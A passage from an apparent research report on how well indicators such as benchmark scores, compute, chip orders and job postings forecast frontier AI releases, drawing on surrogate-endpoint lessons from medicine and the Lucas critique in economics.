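Forecasters often give probabilities instead of dates, such as an 80% chance that a model will be released by June. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the model is released by June and 0.8² = 0.64 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasts that give a range are usually checked for coverage, which is how often the range contains the outcome. 80% ranges should contain it about 80% of the time.

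An analyst can test whether job advertisements add anything to chip orders by running the backtest twice, once with chip orders alone and once with both. If adding job advertisements doesn't reduce the errors, either chip orders are predictively sufficient, meaning that job advertisements add no further predictive information, or there are too few releases to show the difference.

### Granger causality

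Economists have a standard version of this last check, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. Let Yₜ be the number of frontier models that laboratories release in quarter t, and Xₜ the number of chips they order in that quarter. One equation forecasts releases from past releases alone:

Yₜ = a + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₂Yₜ₋₂ + error.

Another adds past chip orders:

Yₜ = a + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₂Yₜ₋₂ + c₁Xₜ₋₁ + c₂Xₜ₋₂ + error.

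Economists say that chip orders "Granger-cause" releases if the longer equation improves the forecast by more than chance would explain, which indicates that c₁ and c₂ are not both zero.

Despite its name, this is a test of prediction. Suppose laboratories invite journalists to a launch event two weeks before each release. In weekly data, invitations would easily pass the test because they improve forecasts of releases, but banning them would not delay any models. A licence requirement would fail the test in any record where nobody needed a licence, even if introducing one would delay models considerably. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that an official can't learn from an event's 20% probability whether a particular decision would change that probability.

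The test also needs a lot of data. Seven years of quarterly figures give 28 observations. An equation with four past values of each series has nine coefficients to estimate from only 24 usable observations.

### Benchmark scores: a backtest of six methods

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. Each method started from either a model's training compute or its release date.

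Two of the methods predict the benchmark score directly by fitting an S-shaped curve, score = σ(ax + b), where x is the release date or the logarithm of compute and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, z, from a straight line, z = cx + d, and then convert z into a benchmark score using score = σ(ez + f).

They tried two measures for z. One was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the single number that captures the most variation in models' scores across many benchmarks.

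Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four roughly equal groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and forecast the next, then fitted it to the oldest two and forecast the third, and so on. For the full methods, they counted errors only on frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every model with an earlier release date or less compute.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
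|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

These are root mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so the best method was typically off by about 8 percentage points. Forecasting through PC-1 produced about a third less error than forecasting directly from release date.

Release date predicted frontier scores better than compute in both two-step comparisons, which counts against using compute as the leading indicator. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores directly for all the models instead of just the frontier ones, compute did better, with an error of 0.102 against 0.146 for release date. That makes sense because laboratories release large and small models in the same month, and only compute distinguishes them. At the frontier, release date probably reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. None of the six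 methods used date and compute together, so the comparison doesn't show whether compute would improve a forecast that already included the date.

All six methods either take the release date as an input or leave it out. A method that takes the date as an input can predict how well a frontier model would score if it came out in January, but not whether one will come out then.

### The forecasts for early 2026

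Pimpale and colleagues then forecast January 2026 scores on three benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps. They predicted Elo from release date and then scores from Elo, starting with release date because developers no longer disclose training compute for most frontier models. Their low forecast assumed models running in simple software the team wrote, and their high forecast assumed the best publicly reported software.

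The outcomes come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It worked with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest to grade a separate survey of 421 forecasters. That survey also asked for the best scores at the end of 2025, so the two sets of forecasts can be compared.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, low and high | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
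| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 54% and 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 55% and 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.73, low only | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

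The high forecasts overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 6 points and underestimated the Cybench score by 16. The backtest had suggested errors of about 9 or 10 points for this route, but some of its windows covered only two months, while these forecasts extended most of a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they had little evidence about longer periods.

The RE-Bench forecast was less accurate. They expected models to reach the expert baseline around December 2026, but models passed it a year earlier. Their 95% range, from August 2025 to May 2033, contained the outcome, but a range of nearly eight years would contain most outcomes. The recorded score covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. They had said that the forecast might be too cautious, partly because little effort had gone into getting the best performance from the models in the RE-Bench runs they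 used, and partly because their method left out reasoning models, which do more computing before they answer.

### What the survey adds

The survey's forecasters were not representative of the public. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted benchmark results well. Forecasters who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

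The median forecast was much closer than a no-change forecast, which repeats the score at the time of the survey, on Cybench and OSWorld, but only slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, where the score was 35%, a no-change forecast would have missed by 47 points, and the median forecast missed by 20. On OSWorld, no change would have missed by 48 points and the median missed by about 13. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 71.7% while the survey was open, so no change would have missed by 9 points, compared with 7 for the median. That score was already close to the top of the scale, which left little room for error.

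Some of the survey's reference scores were out of date when people answered. Its organisers updated the figures several weeks after it opened, and some respondents reasoned from an SWE-bench Verified score of 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%. An analyst who assumed that everyone started from 71.7%, rather than from the figures they had when they answered, would misjudge how well they forecast.

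The forecasters gave reasonable ranges for benchmarks but predicted revenue much less well. The share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome ran from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, but was only 58% for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The forecasts may have been low partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI number from August 2024, but Epoch AI calculates that a more recent figure would still have left most of them well short. Revenue matters here because expected demand drives both chip purchases and releases.

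Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) ÷ 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, but risk ratings, like release dates, are partly company decisions, and the forecasters may have found decisions harder to predict than scores. The survey had no questions about when a particular model would come out.

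More than 400 people made forecasts, but they covered only five benchmarks and one year. If a new technique had raised or lowered every score in 2025, nearly all the forecasters would have been wrong together.

### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark gives a long trend, because researchers keep moving to harder ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many tests into one long series, using a method that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula is

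score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b shows how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores σ(2), or about 88%.

The formula lets an analyst compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models have scores on both models' benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

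Ho and colleagues also ran one backtest. A straight line fitted to the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the capability of the following year's models. They chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models were about to appear, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. A small error in such a year is encouraging, but one cut-off date gives little evidence about typical errors. New test results also change the estimated capability of old models, so a strict backtest would have to refit the whole scale using only scores published by September 2024.

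Ho and colleagues then tested how quickly the method could detect a change in the rate of progress. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling within two or three months. It also falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations, on average. In the real data, the best-fitting break comes in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is 1.95 times the earlier rate, just under the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm. An official who used the same method to check whether a new rule had slowed progress would probably get many false alarms too.

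The index doesn't forecast releases by particular laboratories. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, less than five months of progress at the usual rate, so any of several laboratories could have released the next leading model. The line would also look much the same whether progress came in one large step in December or three small ones spread over the year.

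### Compute and the number of large models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, come closer to forecasting releases by estimating how many released models will exceed the compute thresholds set in law. They start with the world's total AI compute and assume it grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

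| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The table gives the median number of models released by each date, with the 90% range in brackets. Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020–2023, and its ranges contained every count they compared. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because they had chosen the method's main settings using data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. Also, nobody was then training models large enough to pass some of the fixed thresholds, so four of the twelve counts for those thresholds were zero and easy to predict. The 2024 check is better evidence. The method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and the recorded number was 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that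 year's largest model from the actual data.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different calculation but forecasts similar numbers, with around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Both forecasts rely on the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Epoch's range, from about 10 models in its low scenario to about 80 in its high scenario, is wider than Kumar and Manning's.

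These forecasts are hard to score because nobody outside the laboratories knows the true count. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The count at that date could therefore have been anywhere from 33 to 55, a spread more than two-thirds as wide as Kumar and Manning's forecast range for the end of the year.

Much of the doubt comes from models whose developers disclose too little. For many of these, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, and on models with known compute the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model listed at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could easily have used 0.7 × 10²⁵, which is below the European threshold. Using these estimates to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would also be circular, because they are derived from those scores.

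A count forecast would suit the staffing decision described earlier, but Kumar and Manning warn that their forecast may fail once a rule applies. Thresholds could discourage releases of covered models, and the forecast would then be too high.

### GPT-5 and the division of compute

A count of models also doesn't measure the lag between a new data centre and the model that a laboratory trains in it. Forecasting that lag from the size of the next training run can go wrong, as GPT-5 shows. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT generation was about 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. An analyst who waited for OpenAI to have enough chips for a run of that size would still have been waiting when GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

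GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had found how to get more from post-training, the stage that follows a model's basic training on large amounts of text. In Epoch's rough illustration, a laboratory that had spent $200 million on basic training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with only $20 million of basic training and the same spending on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have done the extra post-training on a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

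Those figures cover only the final training run, for which compute fell. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so whether an analyst saw growth or decline would have depended on which measure of compute they tracked.

Final runs may be a fairly small part of the total. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. That would leave less than half for training and serving customers combined, so Kumar and Manning's industry-wide figure of 40% for training alone looks high for OpenAI. In the title of a March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu state that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute spending.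 Their evidence came out after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the stock market.

The share of its chips that a laboratory gives to a training run affects when the run finishes. A run that would take a whole data centre one month takes four months on a quarter of the chips and ten months on a tenth. An outsider who knows exactly when the data centre opened and how large the run will be could still be wrong about the finish date by half a year. The laboratory can also change the share at short notice, for instance when a competitor releases something better.

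### Job advertisements

There is less evidence on how well hiring predicts AI progress. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined open roles at the leading laboratories in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of open roles in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. The share in technical jobs that help customers use AI grew especially fast, from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

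A surge in sales hiring could mean that a laboratory is preparing a big release or, equally, that existing models are selling faster than staff can install them, which is closer to Denain and Hutcheson's reading. They find job advertisements most useful for spotting new kinds of product. OpenAI, for example, had 15 open roles for a consumer device, including one for an engineer on a battery-powered camera system. These listings suggest what the company is building but don't give a launch date.

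Advertisement counts also measure vacancies, not people. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing might lead to ten hires, one or none, and that a team with 20 vacancies might be large and growing or might not exist yet. Research's share of vacancies can also fall while a laboratory seeks more researchers. If the laboratory goes from 20 research vacancies out of 100 to 24 out of 200, the share falls from 20% to 12%.

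Denain and Hutcheson did not test whether job advertisements predict later release dates. A proper test would need monthly copies of each laboratory's careers page, and would have to show that the advertisements predict release dates better than the laboratory's usual interval between releases does. Until someone shows this, forecasting release dates from hiring rests mainly on the plausible idea that laboratories hire before they launch.

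### Which date, and which models

Any test of release dates also needs a reliable list of them. DataHub's copy of Epoch's model database showed about 21,000 entries in March 2026. Each entry has a single publication date, defined as the day the model was published or released. A single date can't record a model's completion, gated release and general release separately.

The results also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI labels a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. GPT-5 could fall outside that definition even though it led on benchmarks. The database also omits models that laboratories never announced, so an analyst who matched data centres only to announced models would learn how long successful projects take but nothing about abandoned ones.

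A forecast's accuracy can depend even on what a company names its product. Many people expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at it. If OpenAI had called that model GPT-5, forecasts of GPT-5's release would have resolved months earlier, even though the model itself would have been the same.

Share prices offer indirect evidence that releases still surprise people. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compared firms whose share prices tend to rise when AI use rises to firms whose prices don't. Over five days around releases by frontier developers, the first group outperformed the second by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after standard adjustments, though the adjusted figure is only weakly significant. If investors had already known everything about these models, the releases should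 have moved prices very little. But investors may have been surprised by the models' quality rather than their timing, so the result doesn't show how predictable the release dates were.

### What a few dozen releases can show

Suppose an analyst has 36 releases, six from each of six laboratories, and forecasts based on chip orders are on average 10 days more accurate than the usual-interval forecast. The standard deviation of this improvement across releases is 40 days. If the releases were independent, the standard error of the average would be 40 ÷ √36, or about 7 days. But releases by one laboratory share managers, suppliers and habits. If the improvements within a laboratory have a correlation of 0.3, the 36 releases provide only as much information as 36 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 14.4 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 10.5 days. The 10-day improvement could then easily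 be due to luck, though a 30-day improvement would be hard to explain that way.

Checks on ranges are similarly imprecise. Perfectly calibrated 80% ranges would contain about 29 of 36 independent outcomes, but any count from 24 to 33 would be unsurprising. From this record, we could identify a forecaster whose ranges were right half the time, but we couldn't distinguish one who was right 75% of the time from one who was right 85% of the time.

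Comparing six methods on only a few frontier models makes this worse, because one method is likely to come out ahead partly by chance. That is a reason not to read much into the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 in Pimpale and colleagues' table. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the method first and then score it on models released afterward.

An analyst can get more releases by going further back, which the forecasters Lucas criticised chose not to do, but the older releases may reflect a different industry. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to models from 2017 to 2023, before the first reasoning model came out.

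## Evidence from medicine and economics

The forecast records come from years when no laboratory needed a licence, so they can't show whether chip orders or benchmark scores would predict releases equally well if licences were required. Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Finding out whether a heart drug keeps people alive may take years, so they often judge it by a surrogate such as blood pressure, which they can measure within weeks. In some trials they have also counted deaths, which shows whether the surrogate correctly predicted the drug's effect on survival.

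### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. By the late 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. Twenty-seven clinical centres started a trial in June 1987 to find out, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry record.

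Doctors first tried the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine on each patient and recorded the patient's heartbeat. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), one of the drugs suppressed premature beats, the surrogate outcome, in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). Only these patients, for whom a drug had already worked as judged by the surrogate, entered the main trial. Each was randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

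In April 1989 the trial's organisers stopped the use of encainide and flecainide because patients on them were dying at a higher rate than those on placebo. The final count, after an average of 10 months, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
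| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from all other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs. The organisers kept testing moricizine until August 1991, when excess deaths led them to stop that part of the trial early too.

Premature beats could still be a good predictor of sudden death in patients who took no drug. The drugs suppressed the beats but also did harm in a way the investigators couldn't identify. Doctors could sensibly use the beats to decide which patients to watch closely, but not to decide who should take these drugs.

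### Prentice's criterion

The same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a correlation with the outcome isn't enough. If a treatment changes the outcome, the surrogate has to register the change. Using R for the treatment, X for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, his main condition is

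P(Y | X, R) = P(Y | X).

Once a doctor knows the value of a patient's surrogate measure, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the forecast of the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out in the average risk of the outcome.

The equation has the same form as predictive sufficiency, but it is a much harder test in a trial than in the analyst's record, where R was always 0. Some patients in a trial get the treatment and others don't, so the data can show that the equation is false, as they did in the arrhythmia trial. If the premature beats had accounted for the drugs' whole effect, and fewer beats meant a lower risk of death, the patients on the drugs would have died less often than the others.

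Prentice defined a surrogate only in relation to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure readings may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, chip orders might be a good surrogate when comparing two versions of a data-centre permit, but useless when judging a licence to release a model.

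His longest example concerns breast cancer screening. Deaths take years to accumulate, so researchers wanted to count diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that the risk of a woman with that diagnosis no longer depends on whether she had been screened. For AI, an official might use a model's completion date as the surrogate, since it comes late in the process. That date could reflect the whole delay caused by requiring a licence to train, as long as the licence didn't change what the laboratory did after training. It would reflect none of the delay caused by a review that starts at completion.

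Prentice's criteria are hard to apply. Checking them requires data on the final outcome under each treatment, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers also have to show that no treatment effect on the outcome remains once they account for the surrogate, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criteria are not straightforward to verify. A later guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls them conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

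A surrogate may meet the criteria without being the route by which the treatment works. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the statistical model behind the criteria leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Random assignment makes the treatment groups comparable, but patients with low blood pressure may still differ in other ways from patients with high blood pressure. Expected demand creates the same problem for AI indicators because it affects both chip orders and release dates.

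### The surrogate paradox

The arrhythmia drugs are an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that the paradox can occur even when improving the surrogate causes the outcome to improve on average.

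For example, suppose ten laboratories would each release a model after 10 months without extra chips. Eight of them will buy extra chips with or without a government subsidy, and will release after 9 months as a result. The other two will buy chips only with the subsidy. They are short of engineers, and installing the chips would take engineers away from the model, so these two would release after 12 months. If all ten laboratories buy chips, they release an average of (8 × 1 − 2 × 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4 months earlier than they would without them. The subsidy increases the number of buyers from eight to ten, but it delays the average release from 9.2 months to 9.6, because it changes the behaviour of only the two laboratories that the chips slow down.

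*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

- Within each treatment group, a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome.
- The treatment makes high values of the surrogate at least as common, wherever one draws the line for "high".
- Among people with the same surrogate value, those who got the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't.

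The subsidy fails the last condition. Laboratories with extra chips release after 9 months on average without the subsidy and after 9.6 months with it. An official who saw only the chip orders couldn't discover this, because the condition depends on release dates under the subsidy.

### Evidence from many trials

In a large trial, a surrogate can correlate strongly with survival for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Patients whose blood pressure falls the most may live longer because they were healthier to begin with or because they took all their pills. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) extended Prentice's approach and separated this patient-level correlation from the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate.

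Researchers who apply the relative effect from a single trial to a new drug have to assume that it stays the same, but with several trials they can check. If three drugs lower blood pressure by 5, 10 and 15 points and prevent 1, 2 and 3 deaths per hundred patients, the relative effect is 0.2 deaths prevented per hundred patients for each point. A fourth drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 points should then prevent about 2 deaths per hundred. Researchers can also leave out each trial in turn and predict its result from the others, which backtests predictions of the treatment's effect instead of the outcome. Because each trial assigns patients to groups at random, differences in their initial health are unlikely to explain a consistent pattern.

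This is much better evidence than a correlation within one trial, but it depends on the new treatment working like the old ones. Trials of drugs that act through blood pressure, however many, would be weak evidence about a drug that also damages the heart.

A single surrogate may also miss part of an effect that several would capture together. Susan Athey, whose education example appeared earlier, proposed a method for combining them in 2019 with Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang. Their surrogate index is the expected long-term outcome for someone with a given set of early measures:

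h(x) = E(Y | X = x),

where x now stands for all the early measures together. Researchers estimate h from historical records, calculate it for everyone in a new experiment, and subtract the average in the untreated group from the average in the treated group. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment in the first six quarters gave an accurate estimate of the effect on employment over nine years.

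The method assumes that treatment is as good as randomly assigned, that the early measures capture its whole effect on the outcome, and that the relation between the early measures and the outcome is the same in the historical records as in the experiment. The earlier estimate that a data-centre permit would delay releases by 0.6 months was in effect a surrogate index with one measure, chip orders. Adding job advertisements and benchmark scores would improve the estimate if the permit also affected releases through hiring or research.

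### Tests of invariance in economics

Economists can rarely assign a tax or an interest rate at random, so they test invariance by looking for structural breaks, which are points where the relation between two variables changes. In the common Chow test, an economist fits the same equation separately to data from before and after a policy change, then checks whether the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain.

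A more demanding property is superexogeneity, which Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined in 1983. Engle and Hendry developed tests for it ten years later. Take the equation

Yₜ = a + bXₜ + error,

where X is chip orders and Y is the number of releases some months later. X is superexogenous if a and b can be estimated from this equation alone and stay the same when a policy changes how X behaves. To test this, the economist first studies X by itself and finds the dates when it shifted unexpectedly, such as a sudden fall in orders when a permit takes effect. The economist then adds a marker for each of those dates to the equation for Y. If the markers improve the equation even though it already includes X, the relation has not survived the policy.

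In *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, Hendry and Santos (2010) stress that no relation can survive every possible change, so economists have to say which class of changes they mean. Prentice's definition has the same limit because it ties a surrogate to particular treatments.

Economists have used these tests to check the Lucas critique, the argument that the coefficients in a forecasting equation change when policy changes because people's decisions change. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found virtually no evidence supporting the critique. Their own example, the demand for money in Britain, passed tests of superexogeneity, and they report similar results from numerous other studies. A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000),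 found that the existing support disappeared once it discounted models with questionable specifications.

If those results are right, forecasting relations often survive policy changes, and an official could trust the analyst's formula more. But a test that finds no break may have missed one. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this with a simulated economy in which he knew the critique mattered. In small samples, the superexogeneity test couldn't detect it.

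Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identify another cause of missed breaks. The standard tests assume that the typical size of the random errors stays the same after a policy change. But when the US Federal Reserve began to respond more strongly to inflation around 1980, the economy also became less volatile. Lubik and Surico simulated a policy change of that size and found that the change in volatility hid the change in the coefficients. Once they corrected for it, they found evidence for the Lucas critique in the simulated data and in real US data. The result from the real data is stronger evidence, because the simulations depend on their model of the economy.

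Even large changes can be difficult to detect. In one simulation, Hendry and Santos changed every coefficient in a two-variable system by far more than would be likely in a real economy, but kept the long-run averages the same. A Chow test with a 1% false alarm rate detected the change less than 13% of the time. When they made a much smaller change that shifted the averages, the test detected it almost every time. A licence that delayed laboratories with large chip orders and sped up those with small ones could therefore go undetected if the average wait stayed the same.

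Ericsson and Irons's finding therefore gives some reason to doubt that every policy change ruins a forecasting relation, but it doesn't show that a relation is safe to use for a new rule. The policies in this literature also mostly adjusted existing practices, such as how strongly a central bank reacts to inflation, whereas a licence would introduce a step that American laboratories have never had to take.

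### Deadlines for drug reviews

Drug approval shows how a licensing rule can directly shape release dates. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992 Congress passed a law that let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes the later targets as a decision on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, though the extra reviewers probably account for some of the drop.

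A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the deadlines had concentrated approval decisions in the weeks just before they were due. This is stronger evidence of the deadlines' effect than the fall in the average, because extra staff would speed up reviews but wouldn't make decisions cluster before a deadline. A forecaster could not have predicted the cluster from a drug's chemistry or trial results.

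Carpenter and his colleagues also found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures but maintained that the conclusions held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the new figures, 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of later being flagged for severe safety problems. Rushed reviews may have caused this, but reviewers may also have approved the straightforward drugs early and left the doubtful ones until last, in which case the later approvals would have had more problems even if nobody had rushed.

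The finding about timing is more useful for AI licensing than the one about safety. If a law gave an office 60 days to review each model, an analyst should expect many decisions near day 60, and the application date might become a better predictor of release than any chip order. The law would then have created a new indicator with good predictive validity and made the old ones less accurate. A deadline also changes the effect of the licence, since two laws with identical safety standards could delay models by very different amounts if one set a 60-day limit and the other set none.

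### What carries over to AI releases

Prentice's question is worth asking before anyone collects data. An official can list the ways a proposed rule might affect a release and check whether each one acts through the indicator. A review after a model is completed, for example, could affect its release without changing chip orders.

The statistical tests transfer less well, mainly because there are so few laboratories. The arrhythmia trial compared about 1,500 patients. If a government required three of six laboratories, chosen at random, to get a licence, it could choose them in only 20 ways. Even if all three licensed laboratories then released their models later than the other three, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 20. Unlike the patients in the trial, laboratories also compete with each other, so an unlicensed one might take extra time over its model because its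 rivals were waiting for approval.

Repeated trials are missing too. The Californian, New York and Illinois laws share much of their text and cover many of the same models from the same companies. An analyst therefore couldn't use them, as Buyse and Molenberghs would use three independent trials, to check whether a change in the indicator goes with the same change in releases each time.

An analyst could instead compare releases before and after a licence requirement. With 24 releases before it, six after it and a standard deviation of 3 months, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √(1/24 + 1/6), or about 1.4 months. If the licence really added 2 months, a standard test would miss the delay about seven times in ten, even though such tests are best at detecting a shift in an average.

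Waiting for more releases would help only if everything else stayed the same. Human hearts worked much the same way in 1991 as in 1987, but GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the model before it, and no rule caused that change. Researchers testing for a break in January 2027 could therefore miss the effect of a new law, or mistake the effect of a new training method for the effect of the law.

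A licensing office could still run small experiments. When several laboratories applied in the same week, it could draw lots to decide whose model to review first, then compare the models' release dates. Over several years, this would give a fair estimate of how much an extra month in the queue delays a release. It wouldn't measure the effect of the licence requirement itself, because every laboratory in the draw would need a licence.

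## Estimates of what compute causes

Chips are not assigned to laboratories at random, so it is hard to estimate what a limit on computing power would do. The data-centre permit in the earlier example affects progress only by reducing the compute laboratories have, which makes their models less capable or delays them. The permit will slow progress a good deal if the past association between compute and capability is mostly causal, but it will do less if much of that association comes from algorithms improving and research teams growing at the same time as compute.

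Researchers who study this link mostly measure capability, not release dates. A laboratory may release a weaker model on time, so a two-year delay in reaching a given level of capability need not delay the next release.

### Inputs that grow together

Suppose that for five years laboratories' compute has doubled twice a year and their research staff once a year, while a capability index has risen by 1 point a year. An analyst fits the equation

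capability = a + b × (doublings of compute) + c × (doublings of staff).

Every pair of numbers b and c with 2b + c = 1 fits this record perfectly. Here are three, with each one's prediction for next year.

| b (compute) | c (staff) | Rise if both inputs keep growing | Rise if a rule halves compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

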